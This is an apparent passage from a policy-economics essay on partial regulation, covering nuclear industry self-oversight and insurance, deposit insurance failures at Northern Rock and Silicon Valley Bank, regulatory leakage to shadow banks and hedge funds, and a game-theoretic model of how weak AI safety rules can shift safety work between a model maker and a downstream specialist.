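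It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare, and the NRC became stricter in the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses the added regulation and enforcement after the accident, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* credits NRC pressure for better maintenance. Peer pressure also had limits. Seventeen years after INPO began work, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not made, spread over at least 62 plants.

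American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million of site cover, inspects plants and gives each an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that these ratings correlate with NRC findings and with INPO's confidential safety index. The correlation suggests that INPO measures something real, though all three assessments could share the same errors. It doesn't show that INPO's grades change how plants behave.

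In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of its pressure vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the coolant. Plant staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years without cleaning it completely or finding out where they came from. Neither the NRC's inspectors at the plant nor INPO's visiting teams had found the damage, and the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer.

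The NRC had nearly found it sooner. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year and look for cracked nozzles, but the agency then let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to limit the owner's costs. The plant's good reputation had also made everyone less suspicious, and a second inspector adds little protection if he trusts the same managers and record as the first.

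### When insurers reduce risk

Davis-Besse raises the question of what insurers can add. Insurers want fewer claims, but insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout, who is mainly interested in AI developers and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asks when an insurer's efforts to reduce claims outweigh that hazard.

Insurers can make a firm safer only if it would otherwise be careless. The most obvious case is a judgment-proof firm, which cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, but executives may also be too optimistic about disasters they have never seen. Insurance adds less when the victims are customers, because a reputation for dangerous products already loses a firm sales. This pressure may be weaker for a nuclear plant, whose neighbours may not buy its electricity.

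The insurer must then consider prevention worthwhile. It can inspect its clients, charge the dangerous ones more, refuse to cover the worst and pay for safety research. Insurers told Trout that they give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. He also expects more prevention from specialist insurers and from mutual insurers, whose policyholders gain directly when losses fall. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers. It also has no competitor, so it can't lose a client to a rival after helping to make that client's plant safer.

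In most other markets, a competitor can offer a lower premium to a client whose risk another insurer has paid to reduce. According to Trout, this is one reason why Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), doubt that insurers make good regulators. They also give examples of insurers that failed to curb moral hazard, set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Yet they accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. Both they and Trout would therefore expect insurers to do comparatively well in nuclear power, which makes it a weaker test of their disagreement than it first seems.

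Liability insurers are also tempted to win lawsuits rather than prevent accidents, because both reduce payouts and winning lawsuits may be cheaper. Trout cites research on cyber insurers whose lawyers help clients keep damaging findings hidden. Price–Anderson leaves less room for this, because reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Neither they nor their insurers can then save much by disputing who was at fault.

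Insurers also do badly where harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos. By then the policyholder may have gone out of business, and a higher premium can't influence a decision it made thirty years earlier. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones where criminals or new technology keep changing the risk. According to the studies Trout cites, insurance tends to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but may encourage carelessness about small, frequent releases.

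He thinks the worst arrangement is a compensation fund that charges careful and careless firms the same. His example is the American fund for oil spills, which depends on a fixed tax per barrel. It spreads losses without giving anyone a reason to prevent them, and he considers it reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

By that standard, the largest layer of Price–Anderson has a serious flaw, because operators owe the same amount for a neglected reactor as for an excellent one. American Nuclear Insurers varies its premiums, but it covers only the first $500 million, and the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Doubling that would still cost a utility very little compared with a major repair. So insurance does more for safety by opening plants to inspectors and making it risky to leave INPO than by charging bad plants more.

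Insurers may nevertheless have seen the danger more clearly than the government did. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 in 1975. In 1992, NRC researchers reviewed actual events, and the insurers' figure proved more accurate. The insurers deserve some credit for this, though perhaps not as much as Trout gives them. Premiums include a margin for costs and uncertainty, which makes the implied risk look higher, and by 1981 insurers knew about the accident at Three Mile Island. Their confidence also had limits. Trout notes that, after inflation, the pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957.

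### A small industry with a regulator behind it

INPO oversees an industry that is unusually easy to monitor. Its inspectors can visit every plant, and the chief executives can all meet in one room. The companies use similar technology and learn from one another's mistakes. A utility cannot escape oversight by moving its reactor abroad or reopening under a new name, as a small chemical firm might. An accident at one company could hurt all the others, so they have reason to take its bad grades seriously.

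Even so, INPO spent years pressing the Philadelphia Electric Company to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the board a scathing letter about the company's management, and its top executives soon left. INPO had known what was wrong before the NRC acted, but the board had much more reason to listen once the plant was shut and earning nothing.

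The NRC is now reducing its own inspections. Congress told it in 2024 to work more efficiently, and an executive order of May 2025 required it to cut unnecessary burdens on plants. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed cutting hours of direct inspection by 38 per cent, which would reduce the annual total at a typical two-reactor site from 2,012 to about 1,250. The commissioners approved the overhaul in March (Nuclear News, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026).

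Security is changing even more. Resources for security inspections will fall by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). By 2028, plant owners will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

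NRC staff justify fewer safety inspections mainly by pointing to the industry's record. Events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as they were before, and serious inspection findings have averaged about 70 per cent fewer since 2015 than in the previous fifteen years. These improvements are substantial, although changes in how the NRC scores security findings explain part of the last one. But plants achieved this record under the old level of inspection, so it can't show how they will perform with much less. The NRC is also raising the threshold at which inspectors document minor problems. Owners must still correct these problems, but the agency will have fewer early signs that a plant is getting worse.

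The law firm Morgan Lewis lists INPO among the contributors to the fleet's safety, independently of the NRC. The NRC's staff, though, justify the cuts by the plants' performance and do not present them as a transfer of work to INPO. In practice, INPO and the insurers will matter more, even if no one has asked them to do more.

Much will also depend on the plants' own systems for reporting and correcting faults, which failed at Davis-Besse. The commissioners kept a regular team inspection of these systems, but it will take place only every three years. *Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC slides by Obadina and Siwy, shows that the team will shrink from four inspectors to two and examine one area instead of four. The NRC will still station at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, if it can fill the posts. In its self-assessment for 2025, the NRC reported that seven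 of its resident offices had fallen below 90 per cent of their planned staffing.

New reactors may also weaken the shared charge. Price–Anderson can treat several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts on one site as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. Six 120-megawatt reactors would then owe a combined $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, while six large ones would owe $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts, such as the 77-megawatt design from the American company NuScale, are exempt from the shared charge. Their owners need at most $74 million of liability insurance under current rules, and the federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. The owners of large reactors would owe nothing for an accident at one of these small plants, so their main reason to monitor the plants' safety would be fear that the public would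 blame them too.

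## When nobody believes the state will leave the rest uncovered: deposit insurance

Deposit insurance repays savers when their bank fails, usually up to a fixed limit. The usual argument for making depositors bear any loss above the limit is that people with money at stake will watch their bank. For nuclear accidents, Congress has promised only to decide later who pays above the industry's cap, but a government that caps deposit insurance tells depositors in advance that it won't pay the rest. The British government in 2007 and the American government in 2023 both went back on this within days of a bank run.

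### Why leave depositors at risk

A bank borrows from depositors, who can ask for their money back at any time, and lends it out for years. If the state insures every deposit in full, depositors have no reason to care what the bank does with the money. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Supplementary Submission to the Financial System Inquiry* describes how savers then look for the highest interest rate regardless of risk, and managers make riskier loans so that they can offer it. If depositors stand to lose something, they may demand more interest from a reckless bank or move their money elsewhere. Either response makes reckless lending more expensive for the bank, and economists call this pressure depositor discipline.

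In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) currently covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, with separate limits for some kinds of account. Congress chose to have a limit, although 80 per cent of the 150 deposit insurance proposals made there between 1886 and 1933 would have covered all or nearly all deposits, according to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023). It is less clear that Congress expected large depositors to monitor their banks, since legislators have mostly discussed the limit as a way to protect small savers.

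Small savers are poorly placed to monitor banks. Reading a bank's accounts takes expertise, and it takes as long for someone with $5,000 on deposit as for someone with $5 million. Large depositors have more reason to make the effort, but even they cannot see bank supervisors' confidential findings. If their pressure makes a bank safer, the other depositors benefit too, even if they did no monitoring.

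### A promise that is costly to keep

Even depositors who could watch a bank will do so only if they expect to bear its losses. Suppose uninsured depositors have 100 at a bank. Watching it closely enough to keep it out of trouble would cost them a total of 1 a year. If they don't watch it, it has a 1 in 10 chance of failing that year, which would cost them 30. The government has announced that it will not compensate them. But if the bank fails, compensating them would cost the government 30, while refusing would set off runs on other banks that cost the public 80.

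| | Government refuses | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors' cost if they watch | 1 | 1 |
| Depositors' expected cost if they don't watch | 3 | 0 |
| Public's cost once the bank has failed | 80 | 30 |

Depositors who believed the announcement would watch the bank, because watching costs them 1 and their expected loss is 3 a year. But they can work out that once the bank has failed, the government will pay 30 to avoid a cost of 80. Watching would then save them nothing, so they don't watch. The public faces an expected bill of 3 a year that depositors could have prevented by spending 1.

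Economists call this a commitment problem. Before a bank fails, the government would gain if it could bind itself not to cover uninsured deposits. After the failure, it is better off being free to cover them, and depositors know this from the start.

Depositors don't have to be certain of a rescue to stop watching. If they think a rescue has probability r, they expect to lose 3(1 − r) by not watching, which is less than 1 once r is above two-thirds. So a government could keep depositors watching by leaving enough doubt about a rescue.

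But doubtful depositors can also ignore the bank until they hear bad news and then withdraw at once. A bank pays withdrawals in the order people ask for them. As its cash runs out, it has to sell loans and bonds quickly, often at a loss, which can ruin a sound bank within a day. The first depositors to withdraw lose nothing, while the last may lose a great deal. If withdrawing takes only a few minutes, a depositor who fears a loss may do better to withdraw at the first bad news than to monitor the bank.

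### Northern Rock

Britain gave even modest savers a stake in their bank's safety. Under a 1987 law, deposit insurance paid 90 per cent of the first £20,000, according to Policy Exchange (2016). A European directive of 1994 also allowed this arrangement, known as co-insurance. By 2007 the British scheme covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000. A saver with £35,000 in a failed bank would have received £31,700 and lost £3,300.

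That loss would be painful, but it gave the saver little reason to study his bank. If he put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 a year, monitoring the bank would have been worth £3.30 a year to him, even if it removed the risk entirely. Once he heard that the bank was in trouble, he could avoid a possible £3,300 loss by queuing to withdraw his money.

At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The Bank of England confirmed the loan facility at seven the next morning, and long queues formed outside Northern Rock's branches that day, according to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. Northern Rock's website collapsed. Britain had not seen a run by a bank's ordinary depositors since Victorian times. On Monday 17 September the government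 announced that it would guarantee all the deposits at Northern Rock, which the committee of MPs judged necessary to stop the run.

The MPs called co-insurance "discredited". It gave savers a reason to queue, but they also had other reasons. Vergara (2022), in *United Kingdom*, a case study of the British scheme, notes that the scheme subtracted a saver's debts to the bank from any payout, so many people did not know how much cover they had. Payment could also be slow. Mayes, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, lists the need to spare depositors a wait for their money as one of the main lessons. Someone who has to pay rent on Friday may join a run even if the state will repay every pound in six months.

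Northern Rock's savers were also late to leave. Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, shows that by the summer of 2007 they supplied only 23 per cent of the bank's funding. Much of the rest came from professional investors. When credit markets froze in August, those who had lent for short periods began to refuse new loans, which crippled the bank before any savers queued to withdraw their money.

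These investors were far better placed to watch the bank than its savers were, and they had no insurance. Yet investors like them had helped it grow from £17.4 billion of assets in 1998 to £113.5 billion in 2007. Shin argues that they left because they were cutting their own risks in a general crisis, and finds no outward sign that the bank's mortgages were seriously deteriorating. The MPs blamed the directors for relying so heavily on such investors. If the MPs were right, the investors had for years financed a weakness that they should have noticed.

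Between June and December 2007, Northern Rock's savings deposits fell by £13.9 billion and its borrowing from professional lenders fell by £15.2 billion. By the end of the year it owed the Bank of England £28.5 billion, almost as much as it had lost from savers and lenders combined. The government nationalised it in February 2008. The chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee later put the expected cost to taxpayers at about £2 billion (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes findings on the creation and sale of Northern Rock plc*, 2012).

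The regulator abolished co-insurance for deposits on 1 October 2007 and covered the first £35,000 in full. It raised the limit to £50,000 in October 2008, as the financial crisis worsened, and to £85,000 at the end of 2010 to match the rest of Europe. Since 1 December 2025 the limit has been £120,000, according to the Bank of England's *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000* (2025).

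### Silicon Valley Bank

The United States had tried harder to stop itself from protecting uninsured depositors. Before 1992, the FDIC generally protected them when a bank failed. Since then, the law has required it to handle each failed bank at the least cost to the insurance fund. If protecting the uninsured would cost more, the FDIC can do so only when the Treasury Secretary declares a risk to the whole financial system. The Secretary must have recommendations from both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and must consult the President.

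Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, mostly businesses financed by venture capital, had good reason to watch it closely, since 94 per cent of its domestic deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. They could have seen that the bank had almost quadrupled in size in three years, and that rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds so far that its unrealised losses exceeded its core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

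On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold more than $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Investors posted warnings on social media. By the end of Thursday, depositors had withdrawn $42 billion, more than a fifth of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning.

The FDIC then announced, as the law required, that uninsured depositors would receive part of their money soon and a certificate for the rest, with no assurance that they would get it all back. Depositors elsewhere concluded that their own uninsured money was at risk. Within hours on Friday, customers withdrew 20 per cent of the deposits at Signature Bank in New York, where almost 90 per cent of deposits had been uninsured at the end of 2022. Several other banks also reported withdrawals. On Sunday 12 March the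 Treasury Secretary invoked the exception, which let the FDIC protect every deposit at both banks, as the GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, confirms.

The government therefore held to the insurance limit for about two days. Officials feared that further runs would wipe out the accounts businesses use to pay their staff. Nobody can know how far the panic would have spread if they had refused to pay. In the week ending 15 March, smaller American banks lost $184.6 billion of deposits while the 25 largest gained $120.2 billion, so people were still moving their money as the rescue took effect.

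### Do depositors watch or run?

Two failures are a biased sample, because a bank that depositors deter from taking a bad risk doesn't make the news. The broader research, which the FDIC surveyed after the failures, contains evidence that depositors do discipline risky banks, by demanding higher interest rates or moving their money elsewhere. It also shows that insurance calms depositors. Individual account records from the United States, Switzerland, Denmark and India indicate that insured deposits tend to stay in place when a bank is under stress.

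It is harder to show that depositors make banks safer. A bank may lose deposits after taking a risk, but that may come too late to change what it does. The FDIC lists seven studies in which deposit insurance increased risk-taking, three that found no such effect, and two in which the answer depended on the economic cycle or the country's institutions. Moral hazard seems weaker where supervision, accounting and legal rights are strong. Most of this research is a poor guide to what would happen if a country merely raised its limit, because a higher limit affects only some depositors.

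Uninsured depositors also have good reason to ignore a bank's condition for years and then withdraw their money in a day. In most American bank failures since 1992, another bank took over the uninsured deposits along with the insured ones. In quiet times, depositors can therefore assume that the bank will probably not fail and that someone will probably cover their losses if it does. Bad news makes them doubt that the bank will survive, and moving their money costs almost nothing.

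Runs have some value as discipline. Fear of a run may make managers cautious long before trouble starts, and a run can shut down a dangerous bank that supervisors have left alone. Supervisors can also treat slow withdrawals as a warning while there is still time to act. But a sudden run leaves the bank no time to correct its mistakes and makes an orderly sale harder, which raises the cost to the insurance fund.

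### Raising the limit, or moving it

In May 2023 the FDIC set out three options for reform, all of which would need an act of Congress. One was to keep a general limit on coverage, perhaps a higher one. This would do little to prevent another run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank, whose ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion. The bank's accounts above the limit held more than $4 million on average, so even a limit of $2.5 million would have left many depositors with a strong reason to run.

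A second option was to insure all deposits, which would end almost all runs. But the insurance fund would have to be 70 to 80 per cent larger to keep the same ratio to insured deposits, and banks would have to pay for the increase. Depositors would also stop disciplining their banks, which would leave that job to supervisors and the banks' other creditors.

The FDIC thought the most promising option was much higher or unlimited cover for the accounts that businesses use to pay staff and suppliers. A company can't easily split its payroll among dozens of banks, and it keeps money there to pay bills rather than to earn a return. If it loses the money, its employees may go unpaid. Savings and investments would keep the ordinary limit. Because losses on those deposits are less likely to spread to other people, a promise not to pay above the limit would be easier to believe. However, it is hard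 to define a payment account in a way that stops depositors from relabelling their savings as one.

When the state extends cover openly, it can also charge for it. In July 2008 Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, told MPs that full insurance up to £50,000 would be a bad idea without a premium linked to risk (Farrell 2008, *King*). The British scheme had no standing fund at the time, so when five banks failed in 2008 and 2009, it had to borrow from the Bank of England and the Treasury to pay out £23.6 billion. Building societies, mutually owned savings institutions, complained that they were paying for larger and riskier competitors.

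A government that denies it will rescue uninsured depositors can hardly charge banks for that guarantee. American law makes banks repay the cost of a systemic rescue through a special charge, but the charge comes too late to make the failed bank more careful. The same reasoning applies outside banking. If a partial rule leaves out a risk whose losses would be too large or too visible for a government to ignore, the state will bear those losses after a disaster without having charged anyone for covering them.

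### Where partial cover can work

The best defence of partial cover is that these failures involved depositors and banks it does not suit. In the game above, suppose that the failed bank is small and that refusing to pay would cost the public 20 instead of 80. The government would then save money by keeping its promise not to pay, depositors would know this, and it would be worth spending 1 to watch the bank. The promise is believable if refusing does less damage than a rescue would cost. It is useful if watching the bank costs the people at risk less than bearing the loss would, and if they cannot just withdraw their money.

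Some arrangements come closer to this than a large bank's current accounts do. The FDIC thinks that a depositor with a few million dollars may have real influence at a small bank. In Britain, the compensation scheme kept co-insurance for claims against insurers and investment firms after dropping it for deposits. An insurer's customers generally cannot demand all their money back on the same morning, though keeping co-insurance doesn't show that policyholders monitor their insurers.

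Investors who buy a bank's long-term bonds are even better candidates. They can study the bank before they lend and charge more if it looks risky, and they can't withdraw their money when a rumour starts. The FDIC suggests that regulators could require banks to issue more of this debt, so that bondholders would absorb losses before depositors did. But if other banks held most of the bonds, refusing to rescue the bondholders could still spread the trouble to those banks.

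## How the uncovered parties respond: shadow banks, hedge funds and AI supply chains

A rule that covers only some firms also changes how the others behave. They may take over business that the covered firms give up, or take less care because they expect the covered firms to take more. Economists have measured how much business moves to lenders outside a banking rule, but for AI they have so far only modelled how one company's duties might change another's effort.

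### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the increase a rule causes in the risk it doesn't cover. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the fall in covered risk.

Suppose a new rule makes banks lend more cautiously, and expected losses on their loans fall from 100 to 60 a year. Some of the borrowers they turn away go to lenders outside the rule, whose expected losses rise from 20 to 30. Leakage, the rise in losses outside the rule divided by the fall inside it, is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. Total expected losses fall from 120 to 90, but would have fallen to 80 without leakage. If leakage exceeded 100 per cent, total expected losses would rise.

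Researchers can usually count loans more easily than they can measure each loan's risk, but the share of lending that moves to uncovered lenders can differ from the share of risk that moves. Suppose a rule leads banks to make 400 fewer loans and uncovered lenders to make 100 more, so a quarter of the lending has leaked. If the uncovered lenders choose borrowers so badly that their extra loans lose, on average, four times as much as the loans the banks stopped making would have, the rule has not reduced expected losses.

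Growth outside a rule isn't always leakage, either. An uncovered lender may be growing because it has a better website.

### The boundary problem

Some leakage is hard to avoid. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that effective regulation puts firms inside its boundary at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves outside it. If no business moves, the rule may be too weak to have much effect.

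Goodhart accepts that this affects his own proposal, made with Avinash Persaud, for bank capital requirements that vary with economic conditions. It also affects "narrow banking", which would confine deposit-taking banks to very safe assets. Such banks could pay only low interest, so in good times savers would be tempted to put their money somewhere riskier. Critics of any boundary will complain of unfair competition, inefficiency and more expensive loans, and Goodhart thinks they are partly right.

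Regulators can move the boundary outwards, but other firms will then be just outside it. Regulators also have little power beyond their own country. In *Border Problems*, Goodhart and Lastra (2010) treat the border between states as a second porous boundary, in addition to the boundary between regulated and less regulated firms.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, estimated that non-bank financial institutions held about $257 trillion in assets at the end of 2024, roughly half of the world's financial assets. This total does not measure leakage, because it includes pension funds and insurers, which have their own regulators and have grown for many other reasons.

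### Foreign branches in Britain

To measure leakage, researchers need a rule that tightens for some firms but not for their competitors, preferably many times. British bank regulation worked this way between 1998 and 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, between 8 and 23 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and revised it from time to time. These minimums applied to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies. A foreign bank's British branch is legally part of its parent, so the regulator in its home country set its minimum, which was typically only 8 per cent.

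Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, compared lending to non-financial businesses by 104 covered banks and 173 uncovered branches. When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks met the higher requirement by shrinking their lending, with no sign that they raised more capital.

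Aiyar and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the FSA was tougher on banks that were in trouble and would have lent less anyway. Its reviews concentrated on management and systems, and changes in a bank's bad loans did not predict changes in its requirement. The researchers also allowed for borrowers' demand, using employment in the industries to which each bank lent. These checks make the causal claim believable, though they can't rule out every other explanation.

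They then matched each foreign branch with the covered banks that lent to the same industries. When tighter requirements cut the covered banks' lending growth by 1 per cent, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3 per cent. The branches were much smaller, with average lending of £630 million against £9.5 billion, but there were more of them. Leakage was therefore

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33,

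or about a third.

Aiyar and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. Preliminary work also suggested that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch. This takes the loan out of the British regulator's control, though the borrower may notice no change.

Their estimate measures lending, not risk. The loans that moved went to banks with lower capital requirements, but some of those banks may have been very sound. The move certainly changed who would deal with the consequences if a lender failed, since a foreign regulator was now responsible for it.

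The Basel III agreement on bank capital has since addressed this form of leakage. It lets a country require extra capital during a lending boom, and other countries' regulators then apply the same requirement to their own banks' lending there. Foreign branches can therefore no longer avoid the requirement, but it still doesn't cover lenders that are not banks.

### American mortgages after the financial crisis

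Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of better technology. They used four increases in the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over past mortgages, and a new supervisor for savings banks after the government closed the old one.

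These changes affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Banks retreated most where the new burdens were heaviest, as they would if regulation drove the shift, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. In a separate model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to technology.

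The 60 per cent is the share of shadow banks' growth that regulation caused, not the leakage rate. Calculating that rate also requires knowing how much lending banks gave up because of the rules. Suppose shadow banks' lending grew by $100 billion, of which regulation caused $60 billion. Leakage would be 100 per cent if regulation had cut banks' lending by $60 billion, but only a third if it had cut their lending by $180 billion.

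Some borrowers also had good reasons to switch. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, apparently because customers valued a better service. Since that adds about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan, regulation alone is unlikely to explain why borrowers chose them. The shadow banks also passed on some of the risk by selling many of their loans to investors and to companies with government backing. Seru (2019), who co-wrote the study, concludes that regulators should analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together.

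### Reaching hedge funds through their lenders

A regulator may be able to influence firms it doesn't regulate through the firms it does. Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people, often borrow heavily from banks. If banks have to manage their risks properly, they should refuse to lend too much to a reckless fund.

American authorities chose this approach after the near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998. The fund had started the year with less than $5 billion of capital and more than $120 billion of assets. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main creditors together, and fourteen of them put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse.

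In April 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, reported that LTCM's lenders had known too little about its total borrowing and had relied too much on its reputation. The group nevertheless recommended better risk management by lenders and more disclosure by funds. It did not recommend regulating hedge funds directly, but left that option open in case indirect regulation proved inadequate.

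This rule was partial because the authorities deliberately left the funds' borrowing uncovered. They said in print that they expected lenders to restrain it. The approach had some success. In 2006 another fund, Amaranth, lost about $6 billion on natural gas and closed without endangering its lenders.

### Archegos

After the financial crisis, Congress required many hedge fund managers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it exempted family offices, which invest one family's money. Archegos Capital Management was the family office of Bill Hwang, whose earlier hedge fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012.

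Archegos made its bets mainly through swaps. A bank would buy shares and pass their gains and losses on to Archegos, which paid a fee and put down a deposit, called margin, against possible losses. By March 2021 Archegos had about $160 billion of positions on about $36 billion of capital, much of it in a few companies. When shares in one of them, ViacomCBS, fell by more than half in a week, Archegos couldn't meet its banks' demands for more margin. The banks sold the shares they held for Archegos, prices fell further, and the banks lost a total of more than $10 billion.

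Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board, Credit Suisse had earned only about $16 million from Archegos in 2020. The bank had let Archegos put down margin of about 7.5 per cent on its swaps, and had failed to impose stricter terms even after bank staff saw the danger.

Competition helps to explain why lenders accept such terms. Suppose six banks each earn 16 a year from a client on lax terms. Each year the client has a 1 in 50 chance of a default that would cost each bank 500, so each bank has an expected loss of 10 and makes 6 on average. A bank that demands more margin loses the client and makes nothing. If all six demanded it, the client would have nowhere else to go, and each bank might earn 12 with an expected loss of 1, making 11 on average. But then any one of them could win the client's whole business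 by relaxing its terms.

The banks also could not see one another's swaps with Archegos, so none could tell how many shares they would all have to sell if it failed. Hwang's firm lied to them about this, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2024. His dishonesty partly excuses the banks, but they could have protected themselves with higher margin whatever he told them.

American Nuclear Insurers and INPO largely avoid these two problems. A regulator that relies on competing lenders to supervise others would have to set a common minimum margin or pool the lenders' information, and would then be doing much of the supervision itself.

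The banks' shareholders bore most of the loss, and taxpayers did not have to rescue the lenders that week. Indirect regulation therefore kept the damage within firms that had capital to absorb it, but it did not stop the uncovered firm from taking the risk.

### A weak rule can make an AI product less safe

In these financial cases, uncovered firms took on business or borrowed too much. An uncovered firm can also do harm by leaving work to a covered one. For many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it, for example into a medical screening tool. Laws that distinguish AI development from AI use may place duties on only one of the two companies.

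Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this relationship as a game with four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose maker, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The maker chooses how much performance and safety to build into the model.
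4. The specialist chooses how much of each to add, and the product goes on sale.

Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing. Customers pay more for a safer or better-performing product, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

The main result already appears when safety is the only thing that matters. Let the maker deliver safety s₀ and the specialist raise it to s₁. If the maker receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are

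maker: δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how costly safety is for each firm. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist then gains 0.5 from each unit of safety, and adds safety until another unit would cost that much, which happens at 0.25. The maker does the same calculation and also supplies 0.25. The finished product has safety of 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

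Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this, but the rule changes what happens if the maker stops investing in safety. Before the rule, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the maker would have lost revenue. Under the rule, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. It narrowly stays in, because its share of revenue is 0.245 and its costs are 0.240. The maker receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which is better than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore cuts its safety work to zero, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

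The table applies the same equations to several rules, with an equal split of revenue throughout.

| Minimum safety required | Safety from maker | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
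| Maker 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Maker 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the 0.49 rule, the specialist contributes 0.24 more safety than before and the maker contributes 0.25 less, so leakage is about 104 per cent. Weaker rules do more damage, down to a minimum of 0.375. Below that, the maker does better by carrying on as before, and the rule has no effect.

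Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire in this way as long as each firm gets a share of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the maker's share is larger. In their own version of the 0.49 case, the firms renegotiate the split once they know about the rule. The maker ends up with about 88 per cent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, but safety is still 0.49.

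A rule on the specialist cannot reduce safety if it requires at least as much safety as the product would have had without the rule. At a minimum of 1.00, safety doubles even though the rule does not apply to the maker. The maker has to do some of the safety work to keep the specialist in the market. However, the specialist makes no profit, so any additional cost would drive it out.

### Why both firms may want the rule

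More surprisingly, both firms in the last row of the table earn more than they would without regulation. Each firm normally pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. Both would gain by agreeing to do more. But once the maker has done its part, the specialist can earn more by breaking the agreement, and the maker knows this.

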